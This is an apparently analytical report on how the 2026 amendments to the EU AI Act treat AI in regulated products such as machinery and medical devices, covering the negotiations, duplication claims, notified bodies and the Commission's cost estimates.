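| Information for users (Article 13) | Partly: instructions, performance and remaining risks | Partly: instructions and the machine's planned actions |
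| Human oversight (Article 14) | Absent, apart from rules on ergonomics and user error | Partly: stopping and correcting the machine |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | Partly: general rules for software | Partly: general rules for control systems |
| Quality management (Article 17) | Largely the same, but no procedures for managing data | Absent, unless the maker chooses an assessment based on full quality assurance |

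The AI Act comes closest to duplicating product safety law in its rules on risk management for medical devices. Annex I of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) defines risk management as a "continuous iterative process" throughout a device's life, and Article 9 of the AI Act uses the same phrase. But device law covers risks to health and safety, and allows a risk if the benefit to the patient outweighs it. The AI Act also covers risks to fundamental rights, and does not mention weighing them against benefits.

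The European Union's Machinery Regulation defines risk as the probability and degree of an injury or damage to health. The maker's risk assessment must include hazards that could arise as a machine learns, if the maker can foresee them at the time of sale. The assessment covers a robot that gradually learns to move too fast near people, but not a camera system that records workers more closely than it needs to.

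The AI Act and product safety law differ most on data. Article 10 of the AI Act requires training data to be relevant and sufficiently representative, and requires providers to check it for bias. The Machinery Regulation makes some manufacturers describe the data behind autonomous safety functions, but sets no quality criteria for it. Medical device law requires clinical evidence that a product works for its intended patients. This catches some biased products, such as software that misses tumours in one group of patients.

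Clinical evidence can miss bias against small groups, though. Suppose the tumour software from the earlier example normally misses 10% of tumours but misses 20% in an ethnic minority. If a clinical study included 30 minority patients with tumours, it would show, on average, six missed tumours in that group instead of three. Even if the software worked equally well for everyone, six or more misses would occur by chance about 7% of the time, so the company could easily dismiss the result. If it also had to examine its training data, it might notice that very few of the scans came from that minority.

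The Machinery Regulation is stricter than the AI Act on how long logs must be kept. A self-learning machine must record data on its safety-related decisions, and these data must remain available for a year, compared with at least six months for providers' logs under the AI Act. The machine must also keep a record of safety software versions for five years. But both records serve only to prove compliance when an authority asks, whereas logs under the AI Act also help providers and users notice problems while the system is in use. Device law has no general logging duty.

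Rules on human oversight differ more than the table shows. Most machines must have an emergency stop, and it must be possible to correct a self-learning machine at any time. Where relevant, such a machine must also indicate what it is about to do and why. These rules suit a robot arm whose movements the operator can see. A radiologist reading a cancer score needs to know when to doubt it, so Article 14 of the AI Act also covers people's tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Device law requires makers to reduce user errors, but not to ensure that a doctor can recognise and overrule a wrong result.

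The manufacturers' complaint is stronger for robustness and cybersecurity. Both product laws already require software to be reliable and protected against tampering, and machinery control systems must withstand foreseeable attacks. The AI Act names attacks on machine learning, such as corrupting the training data or designing inputs that cause the model to make mistakes. A careful manufacturer would probably have to consider these attacks under product law too, so the Act mostly makes an existing duty more explicit.

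The comparison does not support the stronger claim for either law. The Medical Device Coordination Group, in which national authorities for medical devices work together, similarly explained in a June 2025 joint FAQ with the European Artificial Intelligence Board that device law does not explicitly address risks specific to AI and that the AI Act complements that law (MDCG, 2025). RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, describes risk management as a key area where the two laws meet, but lists biased training data and opaque decisions among the risks that regulators had not previously had to quantify.

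### What manufacturers object to

The medical technology industry made the most detailed case that the AI Act duplicates product safety law. Thirteen days before the Parliament's vote, MedTech Europe's *Digital Omnibus Consultation* (2026) asked the EU to move medical devices to Section B. The association predicted duplicate assessments, delays and a shortage of notified bodies. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that the vast majority of AI-enabled devices need assessment by a notified body and therefore count as high-risk, so most of the association's members' AI products would be affected.

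After the vote, Olbrechts (2026) gave two examples on behalf of MedTech Europe in *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*. A company that makes AI software to detect cancer in tissue samples must already prove under device law that the software works, and must monitor it after sale. According to Olbrechts, a separate AI assessment would repeat this process "without adding a single meaningful patient safety check". The other example is a glucose monitor that uses AI, where the risk to the patient cannot be separated from the device.

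The second point is a good argument for having the same experts assess the AI and the device together, but the 2024 Act already provides for this through a single assessment covering both laws.

Olbrechts also wrote that AI devices would remain fully subject to the relevant AI requirements after the transfer, including those on data and human oversight. If so, the requirements can hardly be redundant, and the dispute is about procedure. The German medical technology association BVMed was more consistent in its position paper *AI Omnibus and MDR Revision* (2026). It wanted to add to device law only the AI requirements that device law did not already cover, and so conceded that there are gaps.

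The industry's complaints about procedure are more convincing. One concerns changes to a product after its assessment. The AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", while device law uses "substantial change" and "significant change", with guidance built up over years. If the tumour software company retrains its model on new scans, it may need a new assessment under one law but not the other. MedTech Europe asked for a common meaning. The joint FAQ gives some guidance on changes a company plans in advance (Al-Faruque, 2025, *MDCG guidance clarifies requirements for AI products*), but it cannot change the legal definitions.

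A company must prove in a clinical study that its device works before selling it. The AI Act does not make clear whether supplying a device for such a study counts as "placing it on the market". If it does, the company might have to meet the Act's requirements before it could collect the evidence that device law requires. MedTech Europe acknowledged that official guidance had helped in practice, but wanted an explicit exemption. Such an exemption would solve the problem without moving devices to Section B.

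BVMed's *Simplification* (2025) reports that in October 2025 Europe had 51 notified bodies (auditors) for medical devices, almost all of them authorised to assess medical software. Under the AI Act, they also have to show that they can assess AI. The law firm Osborne Clarke calls the combination a "dual compliance pathway" and says the shortage of bodies competent under both laws is a practical bottleneck.

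The Parliament's transfer of the AI requirements into device law would have removed the second authorisation, but a notified body without anyone who understands machine learning would have been no better at assessing the tumour software. Olbrechts acknowledged that many notified bodies lack the specialist skills, and called for investment and AI-specific criteria for designating them.

The best argument on machinery came from the Parliament's Legal Affairs committee, which had asked to move only that product group. The committee argued that machinery law already covers many AI risks, and this is true for learning machines, safety logs and operators' control. The law also requires an outside assessment for self-learning safety components, as the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* explains in a summary, so makers of these components have some reason to see a second set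 of AI rules as excessive. The argument fails for data quality because machinery law has almost no rules on it for the AI Act to duplicate.

### Combining files and quality systems

The 2024 Act already contained provisions to limit duplicate paperwork. The broadest, the second paragraph of *Article 8, EU AI Act* (2024), lets makers of Section A products integrate the Act's testing, reporting and documentation into their existing product files and procedures. Article 9(10) allows the same for risk management, and Article 17(3) for quality management. Article 11(2) requires a single set of technical documentation covering both the Act and the relevant product law.

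The tumour software company, for example, already has a risk file that lists a missed tumour as a hazard. It could add a cause, such as too few training scans from older machines, and describe how it tests for the problem. It could record the risk of discrimination in the same file. Its quality manual would need new procedures for collecting and labelling scans, but the company would not need a second manual. A single quality management system can cover both sets of requirements, according to *EU Digital Omnibus* (2025) by the law firm Sidley.

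Combining the files does not remove any requirements, however. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), a consultancy's guide to the FAQ, stresses that the combined system must still cover both laws in full. The company avoids repeating work but still has to do the new work on data, logs and oversight.

Many machine makers would gain less from these tools. They can add AI risks to their existing risk assessment, but machinery law does not require a full quality management system from makers that assess their own products. They may have one anyway, because customers often expect it. A maker without one would have to build it for the AI Act. That could be a heavier burden than a device company faces, but it would not duplicate anything machinery law already requires.

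Manufacturers can fairly object that the Act permits integration without specifying how to do it. Device companies generally manage risk under ISO 14971, an international standard that defines harm as injury or damage to health, property or the environment and has no obvious scale for unequal treatment. If the tumour software saves many lives but works less well for one ethnic group, device law requires the company to weigh benefits against risks. The AI Act does not specify whether the same reasoning applies to discrimination, so two notified bodies could judge the same software differently.

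MedTech Europe feared the new AI standards would make this worse by creating a risk process that conflicts with ISO 14971. It asked the EU to accept compliance with established device standards as compliance with the AI Act "where appropriate". That seems reasonable for physical risks to patients, which those standards already cover well, but it would be too lenient on discrimination and on training data that nobody has examined.

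In the final law, the legislators accepted much of the complaint about missing instructions. Recital 37 of the European Union's 2026 regulation calls for Commission guidelines on all three integration articles by 1 August 2027. Recital 21 also calls for the Commission to request standards that build on both the AI Act and product law, so that companies can avoid repeating tests, documents and reports, but it sets no date for these standards.

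Even if the guidelines arrive on time, manufacturers will have only a year to apply them before the product rules start. MedTech Europe had wanted two years after standards, guidance and notified bodies were all ready, and BVMed had wanted at least 24 extra months. The integration articles therefore address the complaint about double files in law, but do not yet help companies much in practice. The Parliament's transfer would not have helped them any sooner, because it would have added work on standards.

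### The case for keeping the common rules

BSI (2026), a testing and certification group that assesses medical devices as a notified body, opposed the transfer. It pointed out that AI Act assessments examine datasets, bias, logs and human oversight, which existing authorisations under product law do not fully cover. BSI has a commercial interest in outside assessments, but the comparison of the laws supports its point.

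BSI wanted to keep the common requirements but criticised double procedures. It wanted authorities to treat a notified body's AI authorisation as an extension of its existing one and check only the new skills. It also doubted that the Commission's proposed single application would work for medical devices, because device law has no procedure for combining a device application with an AI application.

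BSI's sharpest criticism was that the Commission's original proposal, as BSI read it, would have stopped notified bodies from examining and testing the datasets behind AI in Section A products. Manufacturers would still have had to meet the data requirements, but without an independent check. Keeping a product in Section A would then have offered much less advantage over device law, at least for finding bias. BSI asked the legislators to restore these checks.

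BSI also warned that separate rules for each sector could diverge. A supplier might sell the same person-detecting camera to makers of forklifts, lifts and boats. One set of evidence about the camera's training data could serve all three customers under common rules, but each might need something different under separate ones. A company that makes only medical devices would be less affected and might well prefer to deal with one law. The transfer could therefore have made compliance simpler for specialised manufacturers and harder for their suppliers.

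The German Medical Association (2026) raised a different objection in July, when it commented on a separate Commission proposal of December 2025 to revise device law. That proposal would also move medical devices to Section B. The association supported the revision's general aims but doubted that this move would protect patients equally well, partly because hospitals would lose their duties, since device law does not recognise the role of deployer.

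The association argued that human oversight is too important to leave to delegated acts, and wanted it in the device regulation itself. It also objected that the Commission would only have to "take into account" the AI Act's requirements, which would allow weaker requirements. The "deemed" rule in the March position would have partly resolved this objection, but not for the hospital's duties.

Trade unions had concentrated on workers' physical safety, which machinery law is meant to protect. The larger gap for workers is probably that machinery law lacks the AI Act's duties for employers that deploy AI systems.

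Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, reported that digital rights groups thought the EU's broader simplification programme went too far, while companies found it too slow and complicated. For AI in products, the rights argument is strongest where discrimination or surveillance causes no physical injury. It is weaker for a pressure valve that uses AI to prevent an explosion, since the valve has little effect on anyone's rights apart from their safety.

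Some critics object to the Act for reasons other than duplication. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argued that the Act demands too much of high-risk AI in general, and called the omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real". A requirement can be excessive even if no other law contains it, so a combined file would not answer this objection. Critics who make it have to argue about the requirement's costs and benefits.

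### How the legislators described the overlap

The European Parliament justified the transfer cautiously. Recital 23a of the March position says only that the two sets of rules "may lead to overlaps" without added protection, and it names no duplicated requirement. The next recital would have carried the AI Act's technical requirements over to product law, which makes little sense if they add no protection.

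The final law takes nearly the opposite position. In recital 37, the legislators list risks specific to AI, including bias, unpredictable behaviour and a lack of transparency, and conclude that the Act complements product law "without duplicating" it. This is closer to the truth about data and fundamental rights, but too sweeping about risk and quality management, where a device company faces similar duties under both laws.

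Other recitals in the final law are less categorical. According to Recital 5, a product law may sometimes protect people as well as the AI Act does, or better. Recital 42 justifies treating machinery separately partly on the ground that the two regulations "might lead to overlaps". The legislators gave no comparison showing why overlaps justified moving machinery but not medical devices. Machinery law has more rules written for AI, but device law has the more complete system of risk and quality management, so the degree of overlap alone does not explain the choice.

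## What the final law of July 2026 did with regulated products

The Parliament voted to move all twelve product laws out of the AI Act's direct rules, while the Council's position of 13 March kept them under those rules. The final law moved only the machinery law, and the negotiations explain that choice better than a comparison of legal requirements does.

### From opposite positions to a deal

The Council's text did not cover the transfer, according to a comparison of the two texts on Mondaq, a website that publishes articles by law firms. The Council offered companies guidance instead. Its text obliged the Commission to explain the high-risk requirements, according to Hyperight's *EU AI Act Update*.

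National governments disagreed. In February, ten of them, including Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Poland, had asked the EU to clarify how the Act overlaps with machinery law, as Digital Watch's *EU faces renewed pressure to ease industrial AI rules* reported. That was a much smaller request than an exemption for twelve product groups. Germany and Italy backed the Parliament's version, according to MLex's *EU countries maintain diverging views on AI Act interplay with sectoral laws*. Spain, Denmark, Austria, the Netherlands, Slovenia, Slovakia and Hungary opposed it, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission confident of agreement between EU Council and European Parliament*.

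At the Hannover industrial fair in April, Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, promised to push "where possible, to exempt industrial AI" from what he called a regulatory straitjacket, as Reuters reported in Daily Maverick (2026). But lawmakers from his coalition partner, the Social Democrats, urged German members of the European Parliament to oppose changes that would weaken the Act, according to CADE's *German coalition split emerges over proposed changes to EU AI rules*.

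On 21 April, Cyprus, which then held the Council's presidency, proposed four graduated options for a compromise with the Parliament, according to Table.Media's *Industrial AI* (2026). Two days later, Table.Media reported that the member states had rejected any weakening of the rules on industrial AI.

The negotiators met on 28 April and gave up after twelve hours. They had already agreed on the new dates, but the talks failed over the transfer (Bracy, *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms*). The Commission did not support the transfer either (Casovan, *Notes from the AI Governance Center*). But some governments, like the Parliament, had insisted on an exemption, Reuters reported in Carrier Management (2026).

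The Parliament's negotiators had doubts about the mandate they were defending. Kokalari called on the Council to show it was serious about cutting overlapping rules. McNamara, the other rapporteur, agreed with reducing overlaps but warned that moving AI rules into product law could prove "deregulatory rather than simplifying". Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist, feared "twelve separate compliance logics" and wanted to explore alternatives with the Council.

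Sebastian Hallensleben, who chairs the European standards bodies' work on AI, warned in a remark quoted by Casovan that structural changes to the high-risk rules would invalidate some of the foundations of the standards. This was a strong argument against the transfer, since the EU had reopened the Act largely because the standards were late.

Industry disagreed. A Siemens spokesperson wanted an end to "double regulation", and DigitalEurope, a technology industry association, spoke of up to €31 billion in unnecessary compliance costs. That figure comes from one side of the dispute. The AI Act and the product laws overlap only partly.

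Both sides had a reason to settle. Without a deal, the high-risk rules for Annex III systems would have started on 2 August 2026, before the standards were ready. On 30 April Markus Richter, a state secretary in Germany's digital ministry, suggested moving only industrial laws to Section B. Agence Europe also listed several compromises that officials had discussed:

- limiting the Act's duties where product law protects people equally well,
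- issuing guidance on how to combine procedures,
- classifying fewer AI systems in products as high-risk, and
- changing how the Act applies to AI inside products.

The deal of 7 May included some version of each. It moved only machinery, as the Parliament's Legal Affairs committee had asked in February. Siemens and ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-making equipment, were among the companies calling for the exclusion, according to a Reuters report in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Council, Parliament agree to water down AI Act*.

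### Which products moved

The 2026 regulation deletes machinery from Section A of Annex I and adds the Machinery Regulation to Section B. The other eleven product groups, from toys to medical devices, remain in Section A. Parliament's negotiators raised the laws on medical devices, diagnostics and radio equipment early in the talks, according to techUK's *EU AI omnibus deal reached*, but without success.

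From 2 August 2028, the high-risk rules will therefore apply directly to AI in those eleven groups if it meets the revised test for safety components or is itself a regulated product. The company that sells the tumour software will have to comply with both the AI Act and device law, and the hospital will keep its duties as a deployer.

Article 2(2) applies only a few of the Act's provisions to high-risk AI in machines, much as the March position would have done for all twelve product groups. The article still uses the word "only", so it remains unclear whether the Act's bans apply to such AI and whether its maker may use sensitive data to look for bias.

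### How AI requirements will reach machines

The Commission must now write AI requirements into machinery law, in these steps:

1. The Commission adopts delegated acts that add the requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation. That annex contains the basic safety requirements for machines and has nothing to do with the AI Act's own Annex III.
2. The Parliament and the Council have two months to object, and either can extend this period by another two.
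3. The new requirements apply by 2 August 2028, the date on which the AI Act's rules start for the other eleven product groups.

The Commission cannot choose freely what to add. It must make sure that the new requirements reflect the relevant parts of

- Articles 8 to 15, the technical requirements from risk management to cybersecurity;
- Article 17, on quality management;
- Article 19, on keeping the logs that the system generates;
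- Article 72, on monitoring the system after sale; and
- Article 73, on reporting serious incidents.

The table compares this with the March position, which would have covered all twelve product groups.

| | March position | Enacted law, machinery only |
|---|---|---|
| Must the Commission act? | No, it may | Yes |
| Deadline | None | Requirements apply by 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act duties covered | Articles 8 to 15, as far as relevant | Articles 8 to 15, 17, 19, 72 and 73, as far as relevant |
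| Level of protection | No stricter than the AI Act | Consistent with the AI Act |
| If the Commission does nothing | The requirements might count as machinery law anyway | No substitute |
| AI Act standards | No rule that they count under product law | They count until machinery law has its own |

The enacted version protects people who work near machines better than the March version would have, mainly because the Commission must act. It is also stronger than the arrangement for transport, where the Commission need only take the requirements into account.

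The final text drops the "deemed" rule of the March position, so it has no fallback if the Commission is late. If the delegated acts are not in place by August 2028, the only AI rules for machines will be those already in machinery law. Delay is a real risk, because the 2024 Act required the Commission to publish guidelines on classifying high-risk systems by February 2026, and the Commission did not publish even a draft until May.

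Manufacturers could have little time to prepare even if the Commission acts on time. The law sets a date for the requirements to apply but no deadline for publishing them. Allowing four months for objections, the Commission could adopt them as late as the start of April 2028. A forklift maker would then have four months to adapt a product that may have taken years to develop.

It is also unclear how well the AI Act's duties fit into machinery law. The Commission may add only "health and safety requirements", while the AI Act also protects fundamental rights. If a forklift's camera recognises people with dark skin less reliably, they are more likely to be hit, so a duty to test for that bias is clearly a safety requirement. A rule against using the same camera to record workers more closely than necessary would be harder to justify as one. The Commission must take the AI Act's objectives into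 account, including the protection of fundamental rights, but this may not be enough to bring such a rule within "health and safety".

### Standards and testing for machine makers

Authorities must presume that a high-risk AI system meets the new AI requirements in machinery law if it follows the harmonised standards written for the AI Act or the Commission's common specifications. This presumption lasts until machinery law has its own AI standards or specifications, so machine makers will not have to wait for them. The March position did not include this presumption.

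The rule helps only once the AI Act's harmonised standards are available. Until then, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), manufacturers must base their risk assessments on current technical standards and should also consider the latest science and technology to avoid liability.

EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, says in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the change spares manufacturers a separate assessment under the AI Act. That overstates the benefit, since the 2024 Act already combined this assessment with the one for machinery. EUROGIP is more persuasive when it describes the change as a reorganisation of duties whose effect will depend on what the delegated acts contain.

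Machine makers have also lost the option of testing high-risk AI in real-world conditions on their own initiative. The final law gives makers of the other eleven product groups that option, under a testing plan (Article 60). A forklift maker that wants to test its braking system in a working warehouse must instead find a member state that has chosen to allow such tests and has adopted a framework for them, which no member state is required to do (Article 60a).

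### The trade unions' criticism

Ståhl and Romani, the trade union leaders who gave the forklift example, criticised the machinery change in August 2026. They argued that it temporarily leaves manufacturers without AI-specific rules for safety functions, and that workers need a guarantee that the Commission will not weaken the safeguards. They said AI Act standards cannot replace these rules, because a standard can explain how to meet a legal requirement but cannot create one. They also pointed out that the AI Act already had ways to prevent duplicate paperwork.

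The article's complaint about a "two-year limbo" until August 2028 is weak. Even if machinery had stayed in Section A, the forklift's maker would have had no high-risk duties under the AI Act before 2 August 2028. The Commission could also make the machinery requirements apply earlier than that, because the law sets only a latest date.

Ståhl and Romani also wrote that machinery law currently contains no equivalent AI-specific obligations. They are right about data quality, but machinery law does have rules for machines that learn.

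Machinery law could be stricter than the AI Act in one respect. The AI Act exempts unchanged models that were already on the market, but under EU product law each unit must generally meet the requirements in force when the maker puts it on the market. A forklift sold in 2029 might therefore have to meet the new requirements even if the model dates from 2026, unless the Commission adds an exemption.

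The unions have a stronger case about what happens after August 2028. Workers now depend on requirements that the Commission still has to write, instead of ones already written into law, and the word "relevant" gives the Commission some discretion over what to leave out. The call for a clear timetable and milestones well before the deadline is reasonable, and these would help manufacturers too.

The lasting loss is the deployer's duties in Article 26. They are not among the provisions that the Commission must reflect, so an employer whose warehouse uses the forklift will not have them. In the unions' example, nobody can establish why the truck failed to brake. The maker will probably have to design the system to record what happened, but other law will determine whether the employer must keep that record.

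### Limiting duties for the other eleven product groups

For products that stayed in Section A, the legislators created a way to remove individual duties without moving a whole product law out of that section. Under Article 2(13), the Commission may limit a duty only if product law protects health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well as that duty does, and the limitation does not reduce the overall level of protection under the Act.

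A working text of 8 May shows the European Commission's proposal, the Parliament's and the Council's positions, and the draft agreement side by side. Only the draft agreement contains the recital that explains this mechanism, which suggests that the negotiators devised it during the talks.

By 2 August 2027 the Commission must adopt delegated acts that specify

- which high-risk AI systems benefit,
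- which duties it limits,
- under what conditions, and
- how far.

Before then, manufacturers probably cannot use Article 2(13) by deciding for themselves that their product law is good enough. Under the article, the Commission identifies the cases, and a company that skipped a duty on its own judgement would risk a fine.

Quality management for medical devices is a likely candidate for an exemption, because the AI Act and medical device law differ mainly on procedures for managing data. The Commission could exempt the tumour software company from most of Article 17 but keep the part on data. It should not be able to do the same for Article 10, since device law has no rules on training data. For risk management, it could accept the device maker's existing process for health risks only.

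The first condition refers to "health, safety or fundamental rights". On its own, the "or" might allow the Commission to drop a duty because product law protects health equally well, even if it protects fundamental rights less well. The second condition should prevent this, but it refers to the "overall" level of protection, so the Commission might argue that stronger protection in one area makes up for weaker protection in another.

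Koever (2026) reported in *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie* that BEUC, which represents consumer organisations, saw the mechanism as a back door to further deregulation without a new law. This is partly right, since the Commission will decide what counts as equivalent. But the power has limits beyond the two conditions. It covers only Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, which contain the technical requirements and most duties of providers, importers and distributors. The Commission cannot use it to remove the hospital's duties as a deployer or the requirements to monitor systems after sale and report serious incidents. It also cannot use it to take a product out of the Act.

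The Parliament and the Council can each block these acts because the final law makes them delegated acts. The Council of the EU's timeline instead describes them as implementing acts, which the Parliament could not have vetoed. The two institutions have three months to object, and either can extend that period by three more. If the Commission adopts an act on the last permitted day, companies may not know until February 2028 which duties will apply to them that August.

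### Guidelines and joint standards

The Commission's guidelines on combining AI Act and product law procedures are due on 1 August 2027, one day before the deadline for the delegated acts under Article 2(13). Unlike the delegated acts, the guidelines cannot change anyone's duties. The Commission will have to prepare the two together, because guidelines on combining two quality systems would be of little use to device makers if the delegated acts then removed most of one system.

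Article 40(2) requires the Commission to request the joint standards "without undue delay". They are to cover both sections of Annex I, so machine makers could benefit as well. For a toy maker, such a standard might set out one series of tests that satisfies both the AI Act and toy safety law. But the joint standards must build on the AI Act's own standards, so the standards bodies can hardly finish them first, and some will probably arrive after August 2028.

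### Who assesses the product

Article 43(3) still requires a single assessment for Section A products. The final law adds a sentence that lets manufacturers keep any choice of assessment procedure that product law gives them, even if the product contains high-risk AI.

The law keeps the older condition that companies relying on harmonised standards to assess their own products must also apply standards or specifications for the AI requirements. Suppose a toy maker follows every toy safety standard, but the AI standards are not ready in August 2028. The toy maker might argue that the new sentence preserves its choice to assess the toy itself. The better reading is that it needs a notified body, because the condition would otherwise have no effect.

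The law also revived the Commission's proposals on notified bodies, which the Parliament had deleted in March. Bodies already approved under product law must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, but on certain conditions they can assess AI before then. Recital 18 describes this power as lasting 18 months. If that is correct, the power ends six months before the product rules start and helps only manufacturers that seek an assessment early. The article sets a deadline for applying but no end date for the power, so a body that has applied in time could argue that it may continue assessing AI while it waits for a decision.

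A new Annex XIV sets out codes for types of AI, such as AI that processes images and generative AI, and a notified body must use them to specify which types it wants to assess. This makes it easier to see what the body is competent to assess, and partly answers the concern that an expert in X-ray machines may know little about machine learning. Machinery has no code in the annex, so for machines the check on a body's AI skills will depend on machinery law.

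BSI had feared that notified bodies would lose the power to examine training data. The final text of Article 43(3) still refers to the Annex VII rules that give these bodies access to datasets and, where necessary, to the model. A notified body that suspects that the tumour software misses cancers in one ethnic group can therefore ask to see the scans used to train it.

### Implementation by December 2026

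By early December 2026 the main deadlines for regulated products were still ahead.

| Date | What is due |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation applies |
| 1 August 2027 | Guidelines on combining AI Act and product law procedures |
| 2 August 2027 | Delegated acts limiting duties under Article 2(13) |
| 28 January 2028 | Notified bodies under product law must have applied for AI Act designation |
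| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules apply to Section A products; AI requirements apply to machinery |

Work on machinery had begun by August 2026, when Ståhl and Romani wrote that the Commission had launched a proposal to add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation. They presumably meant preparations for the delegated act, since the Commission does not need another law to add them. They wrote that nobody yet knew precisely how each requirement would carry over.

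The negotiated outcome for medical devices may not last. The Commission's separate proposal of December 2025 to revise device law would also move medical devices to Section B, as the German Medical Association noted in its July 2026 comments. This would give device makers much of what the Parliament failed to obtain for them in May. Both the Parliament and the Council must approve the proposal, and several governments opposed the same move months earlier.

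Until the legislators decide, a device maker has to prepare for the AI Act's rules to apply directly to its products in August 2028, even though they might never do so. Similarly, any limits the Commission sets for medical devices under Article 2(13) by August 2027 would become pointless if the devices then moved to Section B.

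## Who gains and who bears the risk

Nobody has yet measured how much the amendments save companies or what burden they place on others. The high-risk rules start in December 2027 at the earliest, so there are no compliance bills, assessment fees or fines to compare. The published figures are forecasts, and nearly all come from the Commission or industry associations.

By the Commission's estimates, support for small mid-caps accounts for less than 1% of the savings expected from its AI proposal. The exemption for regulated products has no official estimate, because the Commission costed only its own amendments.

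### What the Commission expected to save

The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) estimates that the AI amendments would save €297 million to €433 million a year. The better-known figure of up to €5 billion by 2029, from the European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025), covers the whole digital package.

| Proposed change | Estimated saving per year | Main assumption | Final law |
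|---|---|---|---|
| Ending companies' AI literacy duty | €222.75 million | 222,750 firms save €1,000 each | Keeps a softer duty |
| Starting the high-risk rules later | €68–204 million | Compliance costs 34% more without standards | Sets fixed later dates |
| Extending SME concessions to small mid-caps | €2.5 million | 1,250 firms save €2,000 each | Adopts most of them |
| Moving some supervision to the AI Office | €3.7 million | The public sector needs 62 fewer staff | Adopts it with exceptions |
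| Ending registration of systems judged not high-risk | €148,500 | 1,485 firms save €100 each | Keeps a shorter form |

AI literacy makes up more than half of the total even at the top of the range, and the estimate for it is little more than a guess. The 222,750 firms are the EU enterprises with at least ten employees that use AI. The €1,000 is the Commission's judgement, loosely based on a survey of companies that had pledged to follow parts of the Act early. In that survey, 36% of respondents put their yearly cost between €0 and €10,000. Some of this saving will disappear because the final law keeps a softer duty, but nobody has estimated how much.

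For the delay, the Commission started from its original estimate that the high-risk rules would cost providers €100 million to €500 million a year, plus about €100 million for verification. It took the 34% cost increase from the same survey. Without standards, 20% of respondents expected costs to rise by more than 80%, 13% expected a rise of 50–80%, and 27% a rise of 20–50%. The other 40% gave no figure. The average is 34% only if that last group is counted as expecting no increase. Among those who gave a figure, it is about 57%. The percentages are also consistent with a sample of only 15 or 30 companies, so neither average is strong evidence.

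The saving from the delay also depends on the standards being ready in time. If they are still missing when the rules start in December 2027, companies will face the extra cost then.

Excluding the savings on literacy and registration, the final law retains savings of between €74 million and €210 million a year. More than 90% of that comes from delaying the rules and ends when they start to apply. This supports Raposo's argument that the EU mainly gained time.

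The Commission proposed removing these systems from a public database to save each provider an estimated €100, or two and a half hours of work. Companies therefore lost very little relief when the Parliament and the Council kept the registration requirement.

### Small mid-caps

The EU has around 38,000 small mid-caps, about 0.15% of its 26 million enterprises. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document on small mid-cap companies* (2025) bases this count on a study of company records, which found about 31,000 firms with 250 to 499 employees and 18,000 with 500 to 1,499. The Commission assumed that 35–40% of the second group had fewer than 750.

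Figures from eight member states gave a similar number for the smaller group, but the estimate is based only on staff numbers. It leaves out the limits on turnover and assets and takes little account of ownership, so it could include a multinational's subsidiary with 400 employees, which the law treats as a large company.

Many of these firms have little to do with high-risk AI. The largest groups are in retail (4,974 firms) and construction (4,511), compared with 2,277 in digital industries, 815 in health and 689 in electronics. Firms that only use AI gain little beyond the lower fine ceilings, and firms that neither provide nor use it gain nothing.

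The Commission's estimate that 1,250 firms would benefit from simpler documentation appears to contain an error. The Commission assumed that 41% of small mid-caps use AI, that a third of those also develop it, and that the high-risk rules affect 10% of the developers. Applied to 38,000 firms, these assumptions give about 520. Leaving out the 41% gives roughly the published figure. With 520 firms, the saving falls from €2.5 million to about €1 million a year.

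The saving of €2,000 per firm is also uncertain. The Commission assumed that the simplified form, which did not yet exist, would save a quarter of the €8,000 cost of documentation and providing information. It also counted the saving every year, although a firm writes most of the documentation once per system and then only updates it.

The lower fine ceilings could be worth more to some firms, but the Commission did not estimate their value. An estimate would require knowing how often authorities will fine small mid-caps and how close those fines will come to the ceiling.

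### Small and medium-sized enterprises

The Commission expected SMEs to gain mainly from simpler quality management. It estimated that extending this from micro enterprises to all SMEs would help about 7,000 more companies, but did not calculate any savings. The final law will help fewer because it excludes firms with partner or linked enterprises. The Commission's estimate does not show how many of the 7,000 have them.

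SMEs lose part of their advantage over slightly larger competitors. If a firm with 200 employees and one with 600 sell exam-grading software, both can now use the simplified documentation form. The smaller firm pays no more than before, but simpler paperwork no longer helps it undercut its rival. It keeps its advantage on assessment fees and national sandboxes.

SMEs could be worse off if they have to share scarce support, such as places in the EU sandbox or officials' time, with small mid-caps. On the Commission's assumptions, 520 small mid-caps would join the micro enterprises and about 7,000 small and medium-sized firms affected by the high-risk rules. That would add at most 7% more potential applicants, or 18% using the published figure of 1,250 small mid-caps. Small mid-caps may apply more often than SMEs, though, because they can spare staff to prepare an application.

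Extending support to small mid-caps could leave SMEs waiting longer for advice. In the separate bill on small mid-caps, the legislators addressed this risk for one service, the trade defence helpdesk. The agreed recitals, published by the Council of the EU, call for SMEs to keep the same level, quality and speed of help when small mid-caps gain access to it. The AI amendments contain no similar assurance, so a national authority could meet its duties under the Act even if SMEs waited longer.

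SMEs seem to need clarity more than exemptions. When the Commission asked a panel of SMEs about their difficulties with the Act, 30% named uncertainty about its scope and the applicable rules, and 18% named access to standards, guidance and other tools. Only 8% named bureaucracy or duplication with existing procedures, the problem the product exemption was supposed to solve. Good guidelines on which systems count as high-risk could therefore help more small firms than moving a product law to another section.

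### Manufacturers and their size

The product exemption has no size limit, either in the March position or in the final law's version for machinery, so Siemens gets the same legal treatment as a machine maker with 20 employees. Yet industry argued for the exemption largely by describing what the Act would cost small firms.

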